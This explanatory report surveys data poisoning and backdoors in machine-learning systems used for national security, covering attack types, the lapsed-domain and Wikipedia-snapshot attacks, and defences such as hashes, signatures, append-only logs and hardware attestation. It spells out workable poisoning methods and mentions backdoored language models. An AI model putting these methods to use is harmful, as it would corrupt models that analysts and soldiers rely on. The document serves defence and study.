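# Detecting and defending against data poisoning across the machine learning lifecycle in national security systems

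## Data poisoning and what makes national security systems hard to defend

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding data that an AI model learns from or retrieves, in order to change the model's behaviour. Such a model uses examples rather than hand-written rules to learn the difference between a tank and a truck. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its answers fit a large set of examples. Anyone who controls some of the examples therefore has some control over the answers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that wrote signatures for computer worms, misleading it about what a worm looks like.

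NIST uses "poisoning" only for attacks during training. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, also includes corrupting the documents that a trained system retrieves to answer questions. The broader definition suits governments better because a false answer does an analyst the same harm whether it comes from the model's parameters or a retrieved document.

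The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, describes a hypothetical attack in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). A classifier labels people in images as possible soldiers or civilians based on whether they wear fatigues. An adversary has corrupted its training so that it labels anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

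### Poisoning, deception and theft

An enemy could also fool that classifier without tampering with its training data. For example, a soldier might wear a pattern that confuses an honestly trained model. NIST calls this evasion, in which the attacker crafts an input for a finished model and leaves the model unchanged. People often confuse evasion with poisoning. Hershkovitz's chapter on poisoned military systems cites the well-known experiment in which stickers on a stop sign made a vision model read it as a speed-limit sign. That experiment did not alter the training data, and NIST attributes misread stop signs to crafted inputs. Defenders need separate protection against evasion because guarding the training data does not prevent it.

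In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by sending it many queries and using the answers to build a copy. The victim loses a secret, but unlike poisoning, the attack does not change how the victim's model works. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by the direction of influence, which runs from data to model in poisoning and from one model to another in extraction. It puts jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, in the same class as poisoning, although a jailbreak ends with the conversation while poisoning stays in the model for every user.

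### What a poisoner can aim for

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model bad at everything. NIST calls these availability attacks. An attacker can do this by swapping the labels "soldier" and "civilian" in the training data, but may have to corrupt a large share of the dataset. In an early example, researchers wrote spam full of words from ordinary mail, and a filter trained on it began to reject ordinary mail. Such attacks are usually easy to notice because the model's standard performance figures drop.

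A targeted attack changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. For example, the classifier might mislabel only one officer. Other attacks target a whole group, such as everyone in one kind of uniform. NIST cites an impossibility result on defending against these group attacks.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. IARPA calls backdoors trojans. NIST traces the method to BadNets, a 2017 paper in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to assign that class to images with the patch. In IARPA's example, a patch on a sleeve makes the classifier label the wearer a "civilian".

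According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and what the model sees in use. For example, an attacker might add a patch to the training photographs, and someone must later wear that patch in front of the camera. The second step would be harder for a criminal than for an army, which can issue the patch with its uniforms.

A reviewer looking for soldiers with the wrong label would miss clean-label poison, which consists of corrupted examples whose labels are correct. One way to make it, called feature collision, starts with a correctly labelled photograph of a civilian. The attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to bring the model's internal summary of the picture close to its summary of a chosen soldier. Training then pushes the model towards classifying pictures with similar summaries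 as "civilian", including the soldier's. NIST regards clean-label poisoning as the realistic threat wherever someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. In its malware example, an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software labels them. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use false labels.

### Why an accuracy test misses the patch

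Suppose a buyer tests the soldier classifier on 10,000 photographs, and a version trained on clean data gets 9,500 right. If nobody in the photographs wears the patch, the backdoored version can also get 9,500 right, because it has learned the same rule about fatigues plus one that no test photograph triggers. If ten of the photographs showed soldiers wearing the patch, the score would fall from 95% to 94.9% at worst, which is too small a drop to raise suspicion.

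IARPA explains that an attacker needs a trigger that is rare in normal operation, or a natural one that is present only when the attacker wants it, because users would otherwise grow suspicious. That rarity also keeps the trigger out of test sets. Hershkovitz reports that effective attacks leave accuracy on clean data within about 1% of an unpoisoned model's.

Researchers therefore measure a backdoor separately, by its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If 200 soldiers wear the patch and the classifier calls 190 of them civilians, the rate is 95%. According to Hershkovitz, successful backdoors have rates above 90% in many cases. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate this rate, so the figures come from laboratories where researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

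Detectors are scored by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A detector with a good score can still perform poorly in practice when poisoned items are rare. If 100 of a million photographs are poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will flag 90 poisoned photographs and 9,999 clean ones. A human reviewer then has to find the 90 poisoned photographs among the 10,089 flagged.

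### Who could corrupt what, from collection to use

The soldier classifier has weak points at all seven stages of a model's life: collecting the data, storing it, screening it, training the model, inspecting it after training, repairing it, and using it.

The training photographs come from the web, data brokers and the military's own cameras, and people are paid to label them. Anyone who can publish a picture online can add to the web photographs, and a broker can sell one tainted batch to many customers. Deliberate mislabelling is hard to distinguish from unreliable work. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, though not necessarily malicious. Once the photographs are on a server, an employee or intruder with permission to change files can swap pictures or edit labels.

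Screening should catch some poisoned data, but anyone who controls the cleaning scripts can add poison as the data passes through. Even legitimate cleaning can hide tampering, because standardising the images may remove the small irregularities that would have revealed a doctored one.

Developers usually download a model that someone else has trained on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller one. Whoever built or hosted the original model may have left a backdoor in it. A cloud company that runs the training controls the whole process. NIST also lists attackers who alter the source code, including third-party libraries. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server, so one of them can send a harmful update without showing the data behind it. NIST calls direct interference with the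 parameters "model poisoning". The buyer of a finished model may be unable to distinguish model poisoning from data poisoning, since both can leave the same backdoor.

The attacker does not need to do anything during inspection, though a supplier who also provides the test photographs can make sure none of them shows the trigger patch. Repair usually involves more training on data the owner believes to be clean, which gives anyone who could have corrupted the original data another chance to do so.

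A system remains exposed to poisoning after it is deployed. NIST describes detectors guarding industrial plants that operators retrain on live sensor readings. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the detector to ignore a real attack later. Some language models use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and answer from them. Anyone who can edit or plant one of those documents can influence the answer without changing the model.

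### Who the attackers are, and what they have done so far

Hershkovitz lists states and their contractors, insiders, business rivals, criminals, suppliers, activists and lone amateurs as possible attackers. The evidence is stronger for some than for others. For instance, the memorandum's example of states working through semi-criminal groups is NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017 that had nothing to do with training data. Activists are easier to document because they publicize their efforts. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to spoil their pictures as training data for any company that scrapes them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers people with broader ambitions, though wanting to corrupt a model does not mean they can do it.

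Hershkovitz also presents four "real-world" cases, but two of them are experiments. In one, published in 2023, researchers showed that an attacker could insert material into the copies of Wikipedia and LAION, a large web image collection, that developers use for training. In the other, from 2018, Jagielski and colleagues corrupted a research dataset on warfarin, a blood thinner, and changed the calculated dose for 75% of the patients in it by an average of about 93%. No one took a wrong dose. The memorandum also calls PoisonGPT, an altered language model, an incident, but it was a security company's demonstration. The widely quoted finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model also comes from an experiment.

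The two real operations look rather different from the laboratory work. In March 2016, Twitter users bombarded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation, with racist and abusive messages. Within 16 hours it was producing Holocaust denial, and Microsoft shut it down. The company blamed a coordinated attack but never disclosed the exact weakness, so it is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it was just repeating. The other is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of fake news sites whose links have spread through Wikipedia.

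None of these cases involves a backdoor in a military or intelligence system, and IARPA's soldier classifier is only an illustration. Hershkovitz calls poisoning attacks "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs" (large language models) in an early chapter, but an "operational threat" at the start of the part on defence. "Operational threat" is a fair description of the contamination of public sources, while "largely theoretical" better fits the public record on hidden triggers. That record is weak evidence of safety, though, because a working backdoor would have no visible effect until its owner used it, and a government that found one might well keep it secret.

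### What is different about government use

Military and intelligence agencies share most of these weaknesses with companies, but theirs are harder to defend, partly because they take so much data and software from outside. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military has used the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Maven searches material from satellites, data brokers, social media and the military's own drones and sensors, and has integrated Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic. Nobody in the Pentagon can vouch first-hand for all of this data and the model. IARPA's *TrojAI*, a 2024 summary of the agency's research programme on backdoors, describes large crowdsourced datasets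 as "impractical to secure or monitor" and warns that a backdoor may survive when a developer adapts a published model to a new task.

Unlike a fraudster who wants money this quarter, a state can also plant a backdoor and leave it unused for years. Hershkovitz suggests triggers that routine peacetime operation would never set off, such as markings on enemy vehicles or a kind of radio interference found only in war. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, treats poisoning as something the United States might do covertly to an adversary's AI and must expect in return, with surveillance, targeting and logistics models the most likely targets. States also recruit insiders, whom Hershkovitz considers more dangerous than disgruntled employees because they combine an employee's access with an intelligence service's patience.

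Failures in national security systems can do more harm than failures in commercial ones, and defenders may have fewer chances to notice them. The operators of a shopping site that recommends the wrong shoes find out from thousands of customers by the next morning, but a classifier that identifies soldiers may encounter its trigger only once. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, lists misidentified targets, greater collateral damage and unintended escalation among the possible results of a bad recommendation, even where a human remains formally in control. An average error rate is of little use to a commander in assessing a failure that an enemy can trigger at a chosen time. Because there are almost no confirmed attacks to study, defenders have to practise on backdoors that their own colleagues made.

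### A first map of the defences

Hershkovitz groups the available defences into four layers and argues that no single one is enough.

| Layer | Main tools | Weaknesses the memorandum concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Records of where data came from; cryptographic checks that it has not changed | Heavy record-keeping; no help if the source was bad to begin with |
| Resilience | Training methods that limit the influence of any one example; several models that vote | Computing cost; some loss of accuracy; guarantees that often cover only narrow attacks |
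| Detection | Screening of data before training; searches for triggers and odd internal activity afterwards | Clean-label poison looks normal; searches rest on assumptions about the trigger |
| Remediation | Cutting out suspect parts of the model; "unlearning" bad examples; retraining on verified data | Backdoors may survive; repair can damage the model; retraining is expensive |

For the soldier classifier, prevention would mean knowing who took each photograph and whether anyone had altered it since. Resilience would keep a handful of doctored photographs from determining the classifier's output. Detection might find those photographs or, if not, the patch's odd effect on the trained model. Remediation would try to remove that effect without damaging the rest of what the model had learned. Hershkovitz adds that none of this replaces ordinary personnel security, since someone with enough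 access can get past all of these defenses.

The memorandum's central judgement on all four is that defences lag behind attackers. Its most striking support is the claim that "empirical studies repeatedly show" leading detectors doing only slightly better than chance at realistic levels of poison. The footnote cites a single preprint, on AI code generators, which is thin evidence for a claim about the whole field. NIST gives a more general reason for pessimism, which is that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, so the main evidence for most defences is that they have worked so far. Kristopher Reese, who manages IARPA's backdoor programme, said in 2024 that models "can be trojaned with relative ease" and that detection can be harder, especially in larger models. He also said that his teams were proving the problem could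 be solved.

Hershkovitz's argument that defences lag combines two separate problems. Some defences do not work well against a careful attacker, which better research might fix. Others work but go unused because they slow development, use computing time or discard good data, and many organisations would rather accept the risk. This second problem comes from budgets, deadlines and buyers' requirements, and a government could start to address it now.

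## Web datasets: checking that content has not changed since it was catalogued

One defence that works at the collection stage often goes unused. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker would get corrupted examples into a huge training set, a question that most earlier research had skipped. The paper assumes that the attacker has little money and no inside help, and that everyone who maintains the dataset is honest. It identifies two methods of attack, one exploiting the delay between cataloguing and download and the other exploiting the delay between a bad edit and its correction.

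### Web addresses that change hands

LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. It leaves out the images themselves because storing and sharing them would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that downloads whatever is at each address that day.

The dataset's list of web addresses and captions stays fixed, but the pictures at those addresses can change. Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can lease the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainer and a later user see different things at the same address. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are part of the list.

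To find out how much of the datasets' content was on domains for sale, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and then checked prices. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are also at risk. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

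To test whether a share as small as 0.01% could do harm, the team simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked ten pictures and a wrong label for each, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to images on purchasable domains, then replaced all 1,000 images with the chosen picture. A model trained on this copy to match pictures with captions gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label. In a parallel test, nine of ten harmless pictures set off a filter meant for sexual content. Poisoning each picture took only 0.00025% of the dataset. An enemy could use the same method on the soldier classifier by pairing one officer's photograph with a thousand captions about civilians.

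The researchers bought six domains from each dataset, but their server logged every request and answered it with a "not found" error, so nobody outside the team received a poisoned image. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests to the domains. More than 800 downloads met this test, and a real attacker could have poisoned any of them. The team also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried such an attack. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

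### Wikipedia edits that outlive their correction

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and publishes complete copies for them instead. At the time of the study, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in the copy. But the copying program went through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia published the start time. An attacker could therefore estimate when the program would reach an article and edit that article shortly before, which the study calls frontrunning. Even if volunteers fixed the live page minutes later, the published copy would keep the false version permanently.

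The researchers made no edits, because they thought it would be unethical to vandalise the encyclopedia, and worked from past records instead. They could predict when an article would be copied to within about an hour, allowing for all their uncertainty, and about 32% of corrections took longer than an hour. For each article, they checked whether an edit made at the predicted time would come before the copy, and estimated how likely it was to survive until then. Averaging over all articles, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, and the highest figure was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable.

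The 6.5% figure is a lower bound only with respect to timing, because the team made cautious assumptions about when each article was copied. It also assumes that Wikipedia does nothing to stop someone editing articles on that scale, and the team expects that blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below it. Those limits would have much less effect on an attacker targeting a few dozen articles, such as those about a disputed border, who could also try to poison the same page several times.

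### One photograph through the hash check

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of a file. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file that matches a given fingerprint.

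Suppose a maintainer catalogues a photograph of a soldier on a hobbyist's website. The maintainer's program downloads the file, computes a fingerprint that begins 9f2c, and stores it in the list next to the address and caption. Two years later the hobbyist lets the domain lapse, and an attacker buys it and puts a different picture at the same address. A defence contractor then downloads the dataset. Its program fetches the attacker's file, computes a fingerprint that begins 41b7, finds that it doesn't match the one in the list, and discards the picture. The contractor loses one training example, but it detects the change without having to know who owns the domain or look at the picture.

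The check depends on what is hashed and which hash function is used. LAION-5B, a successor with more than five billion images, first came with hashes of the text of each address and caption, which would match no matter what picture was at the address. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 and warns that an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until it matches a weaker hash such as MD5. The best-known attacks on MD5 create two new files with the same hash, so the attacker would first have to get the harmless one into the catalogue. That is harder than buying a lapsed domain, but a patient state could do it.

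### Two thirds of the pictures fail

A hash check rejects any image file that has changed, even if the change is harmless. Websites often shrink, crop or recompress their images, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have discarded 1.8 million available images, although the team had searched this dataset and found no sign of an attack. The study did not measure how much accuracy a model would lose by training only on the third that matched.

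A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, so a resized copy still matches. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

An organisation that can afford the storage can instead download the data once, keep its own copy, and hash that. *Trainwreck* puts such a reference copy first among its defences. Later changes on the web then do no harm, though the copy may already contain poisoned data that attackers put online before the download. This seems better value for a military buyer than for a university lab, since a few hundred terabytes of storage is a small item in a weapons budget.

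### Making the snapshot harder to time

Hashes don't protect against false text in Wikipedia, because the text is already in the official copy when anyone computes its hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest changing the timing of the copy instead.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. According to the study, vandalism on English Wikipedia takes an average of 2.5 hours to correct. If the copying takes 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 10% chance of being present when the article is copied (2.5 divided by 24), so roughly 90% of attacked articles are copied without the malicious edit. This assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

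The other way is to copy an article, wait before releasing it, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. The study estimates that volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. A one-day delay would cut the share of bad edits left in the copy from half to a tenth. The corrections must come from trusted moderators because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to remove accurate text.

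Both methods depend on someone noticing the edit. Fewer people watch obscure articles and small language editions, and a careful attacker can choose them. A delay also does not keep out material that editors leave in place, such as the Pravda network's links.

### Unchanged does not mean honest

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the maintainer catalogued it. If an image was already poisoned by then, it will still pass the check. An attacker can get doctored images into the list with valid hashes by publishing them and waiting for the next crawl, or by buying a lapsed domain before the maintainer computes the hashes.

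In 2023, Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset. LAION (2024), the organisation behind the dataset, compared it with lists of links and image hashes from child protection groups and issued a cleaned version. It removed 2,236 links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse*. A check for changes since cataloguing would have missed these images because they were in the dataset from the start. LAION instead used hashes to find files that experts had already identified as bad. This method is much less useful against poisoning, because an attacker can make new images for each target that won't be on any list.

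The check also works only if the list is genuine. Someone who can edit the list can replace both the address and the fingerprint, so security agencies also want maintainers to sign their data.

Raw web crawls are even harder to check. Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION and many language datasets come, has no moderators and no approved original to compare against. The best defense Carlini and colleagues can suggest is consensus, for example trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This rule would also discard pictures that appear only once, which might include many that an intelligence agency wants.

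### Who adopted the checks

The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets before publishing, and six added SHA-256 hashes of their images. Two older face datasets already had them. The table shows the state of seven datasets as Carlini and colleagues reported it in the final version of their paper. One of the seven datasets was released after the paper's first version.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Hashes of the images |
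|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | Already had them |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | None |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | Added |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | Added, optional |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | Perceptual only |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | Added |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | None |

Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper does not report that it changed its procedure.

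Publishing hashes helps only if the user's software checks them. The team examined the six most popular download scripts for each of the two face datasets and found only one per dataset that could do so. For larger datasets, most people use a free program called img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The researchers added a checking option to it, but as of October 2026 the documentation on PyPI's *img2dataset* page still lists that option as off by default. The program computes and stores a SHA-256 fingerprint of each image it downloads, but compares it with the published one only if the user turns the option on. The documentation recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe", warns that some rejected images are still good, and gives an example command that uses MD5.

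The paper's academic reviewers objected that its attacks reveal no fundamental flaw because they work only where standard protections are missing. The authors replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those protections, and that three new ones had appeared without hashes even after they published their warning. They also reported that LAION-400M's maintainers had made the hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Both sides have a point, since the paper contains no new cryptography but the authors explain why existing methods had not solved the problem.

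Some later datasets have done better. *DataComp* (2023) introduced a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images with a SHA-256 hash for each, which it describes as a "safeguard for data poisoning". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) put downloads of the DataComp datasets at 2.2 million and noted that users must still fetch every picture from its web address. The format is also spreading to video. In August 2026 LAION released a dataset built on 1.3 billion video addresses, and LAION's *Dataset Versions* page offers some editions as addresses and metadata alone. The addresses belong to video platforms, whose domains are unlikely to lapse, but exact hashes would probably be less practical there because platforms often re-encode their videos.

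Governments have taken up the study's advice almost unchanged. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, published voluntary guidance called *AI Data Security*. It advises dataset maintainers to publish hashes and periodically recheck the web addresses they list, and users to discard any data that fails the hash check. It recommends random or delayed snapshots for sites like Wikipedia. It also advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data properly not to use it for now, which is stricter than anything in the study.

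### Checking what automated curators select

Developers use models to select images for web datasets because people cannot review billions of them. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how several large pipelines do this. LAION's pipeline keeps images that a model rates as matching their captions. The pipeline for DINOv2, a vision model, starts from a trusted set and searches 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, ending with 142 million. Neither test checks whether an image is malicious, and an attacker can make one that passes.

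Gupta and Passerone add a detector between curation and training. An existing model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier labels each list normal or poisoned. They trained the classifier on at most 500 images, half of them with small pixel changes designed to fool a vision model. The best version made no mistakes on the rest of that set, and it also did best in larger tests that brought the total to 176,200 images. The detectors were weaker against C&W, a method that looks for the smallest change that will fool a model.

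These results do not yet amount to a working defence. Half the pictures in the large tests were poisoned, compared with one in ten thousand or fewer in the attacks that Carlini and colleagues studied, so false alarms would again far outnumber real detections. Gupta and Passerone also did not train a model on their altered pictures to see whether the pictures damaged it. The pictures that Carlini and colleagues swapped into LAION-400M were ordinary photographs with the wrong captions, so such a detector would have had no pixel changes to find, whereas a hash check would have rejected them.

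## The 2025 allied guidance: signing and tracing data and models

In May 2025, the NSA published *AI Data Security* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance covers much more than web datasets. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. It is advisory, and the agencies offer it without guarantees.

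The guidance sorts the risks into three areas. The data supply chain covers where data comes from and who handles it. Maliciously modified data covers deliberate poisoning, though the agencies also include accidental errors here, such as duplicates and missing labels. Data drift is when the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data, for instance because a new kind of malware appears.

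Drift can look like poisoning because both can make a model perform worse. The NSA's rule of thumb is that slow changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This rule is better at detecting vandalism than an attack by an intelligence service. A backdoor barely affects ordinary performance, and an attacker who can add data at every retraining can poison the model gradually.

The agencies arrange their measures by six lifecycle stages, which they take from NIST.

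| Stage in the guidance | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Plan and design | Decide how to protect the data before collecting it; work out who might attack it |
| Collect and process data | Check that data is authentic; control access; encrypt transfers; clean the data |
| Build and use the model | Protect the data and the training environment from tampering |
| Verify and validate | Test the model against attacks, and again whenever new data or user feedback goes in |
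| Deploy and use | Limit access; watch for abnormal behaviour |
| Operate and monitor | Reassess the risks; look for breaches and drift; plan for incidents |

Much of this guidance is ordinary computer security. The signatures and records it recommends bear most directly on poisoning. Together they can form a tamper-evident pipeline, a chain of data handling and training steps in which unauthorised changes leave a detectable trace.

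### What a signature adds to a hash

A digital signature can reveal changes to data even when an attacker can edit the list of hashes. The signer keeps a private key secret and has a matching public key that anyone may have. To sign a photograph, her program computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's program computes the hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If the photograph has changed, the check fails. An attacker cannot make a valid signature for the altered photograph without the private key.

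The recipient still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate authority confirms this by signing a statement that links the key to a name. The NSA recommends using trusted authorities and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, because a large enough quantum computer could forge signatures made with most of today's methods. The precaution is sensible for military records, which may have to remain reliable for decades.

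### From the camera to the deployed model

Suppose an army unit sends in 10,000 photographs for the soldier classifier. Someone checks them as far as possible, a program hashes each one, and the officer responsible signs the list of hashes together with the source and date. The photographs and their hashes then go into a database.

Over the following months, people crop photographs and correct labels. Under the guidance, each lasting change creates a new entry and leaves the old one in place, and whoever made the change signs it. A log records every step. When training begins, the training program verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the NSA advises aborting the training and auditing the whole database for changes.

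The guidance covers signing data in much more detail than signing code. But a training script could add the patch to photographs as it loads them, without changing the stored copies. The developers should therefore also sign the script and its settings, including the versions of any software libraries. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, provides a format for the resulting record, in which identity A attests that process P, with inputs I, produced model X.

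The finished model is signed last. It usually consists of several files, such as the weights (another name for the parameters) and a configuration file. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine a genuine old file with genuine new ones, so the signing program hashes every file and signs a single list of the hashes. It should do this as soon as training ends because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, an insider could otherwise alter the model before publication.

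The army unit that receives the model checks the signature after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The unit must also decide whose signatures to accept, because an attacker can sign a poisoned model with his own key and the signature will be valid.

Free software already exists for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released its signing program in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and published a standard format for the signatures two months later (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The chip company NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. As of September 2025, signed records of how a model was made were still only planned for the OpenSSF program. Users can check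 a basic signature to confirm that the files are as the publisher left them, but it gives no information about the training data.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An administrator can edit an ordinary log file to hide wrongdoing. The NSA therefore recommends an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but cannot change or remove them without detection. One common way to build such a ledger is with a hash tree.

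A log might hold four entries about one photograph. Entry 1 records the photograph's arrival, entry 2 records that an annotator labelled it "soldier", entry 3 records that a script cropped it, and entry 4 records that it joined the training set. The log program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. In the table, H(x, y) means the hash of x followed by y.

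| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | R4 = H(h12, h34) |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4) |
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4 |

The agency signs R4 and sends copies to outsiders, such as an inspector general. If the administrator later changes entry 2 to read "civilian", h2 changes, which changes h12 and therefore the root. The new root will not match the inspector general's copy.

To confirm that entry 3 is in the log, the inspector needs only the entry, h4 and h12. She computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with R4. In a log of about a million entries, she would need 20 hashes besides the entry.

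She can also check that the agency has only added entries to the log. If it adds entries 5 and 6, the new root is R6 = H(R4, h56), where h56 is the hash of the new pair. Given h56, she can compute R6 from R4, the root she already holds. If the old entries had changed, her result would not match the agency's new root.

The method works only if someone outside the agency's control keeps the old roots. An administrator who holds every copy of them can alter entries, rebuild the tree and present a consistent forgery. The tree also does not show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it.

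The NSA concedes that an agency may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant. If the agency deletes a photograph, it can keep the hash in the log, but investigators can no longer examine the picture for a doctored patch.

### Checking which program the computer ran

The log shows which training script the developers approved, but a cloud company's administrator could run a different script and record the approved one. Hardware attestation can defend against this. Some processors can create a secure enclave, a protected area designed to keep out even the machine's administrator. The processor hashes the code loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip.

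The army can ask for this signed report before it releases its photographs. It sends a random number with the request, and the chip includes that number in its reply, so the administrator cannot reuse an old report. The army then compares the hash with that of the approved script. If they match, it sends the encrypted photographs to the enclave.

The NSA recommends secure enclaves for processing data, though it does not give a procedure like this one. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe an Intel Labs prototype that combines trusted hardware with tamper-evident logs, and they tried it on two example pipelines. Intel sells processors with enclaves, and anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the company that made the chip. Attestation also does not check the quality of the data, so if the photographs contain a backdoor, running the approved script on a genuine chip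 will still produce a backdoored model.

### An outsider, an insider and a bad supplier

Suppose first that an outsider breaks into the storage server and replaces 50 photographs. When training begins, the program finds 50 files that do not match their signed hashes, and it stops. Investigators can see which files changed and restore them from a backup. The attacker can also replace the hashes, but he cannot sign the new list unless the agency has left its private key on the same server. He can still halt the run by altering a single file.

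An insider with signing rights is harder to stop. Suppose an annotator changes the labels of 50 soldiers wearing the patch to "civilian" and signs each change, as the rules require. Every check passes. The log records whose key signed the changes and when, which may deter her and will help investigators if they become suspicious, though she may claim that someone stole her key. The agency could also require a second person to approve each label change. The guidance does not ask for this, but it would force her to find an accomplice or fool a colleague.

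Signature checks cannot distinguish an outsider with a stolen key from an insider. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a format that supports short-lived certificates, which give an attacker less time to use a stolen key. It cites the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, as an example of leaked keys, but the intruders inserted malicious code into the company's build system. The company then signed the result itself, so better protection for the key would not have prevented the attack.

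The third attacker is a data broker who sells the army 100,000 photographs, 100 of them doctored. The broker signs the collection and delivers exactly what he signed. The army hashes the files, logs their arrival and trains on them, and every signature and hash matches. With a complete provenance record, the army could trace the poison to the broker, but it would have no reason to look.

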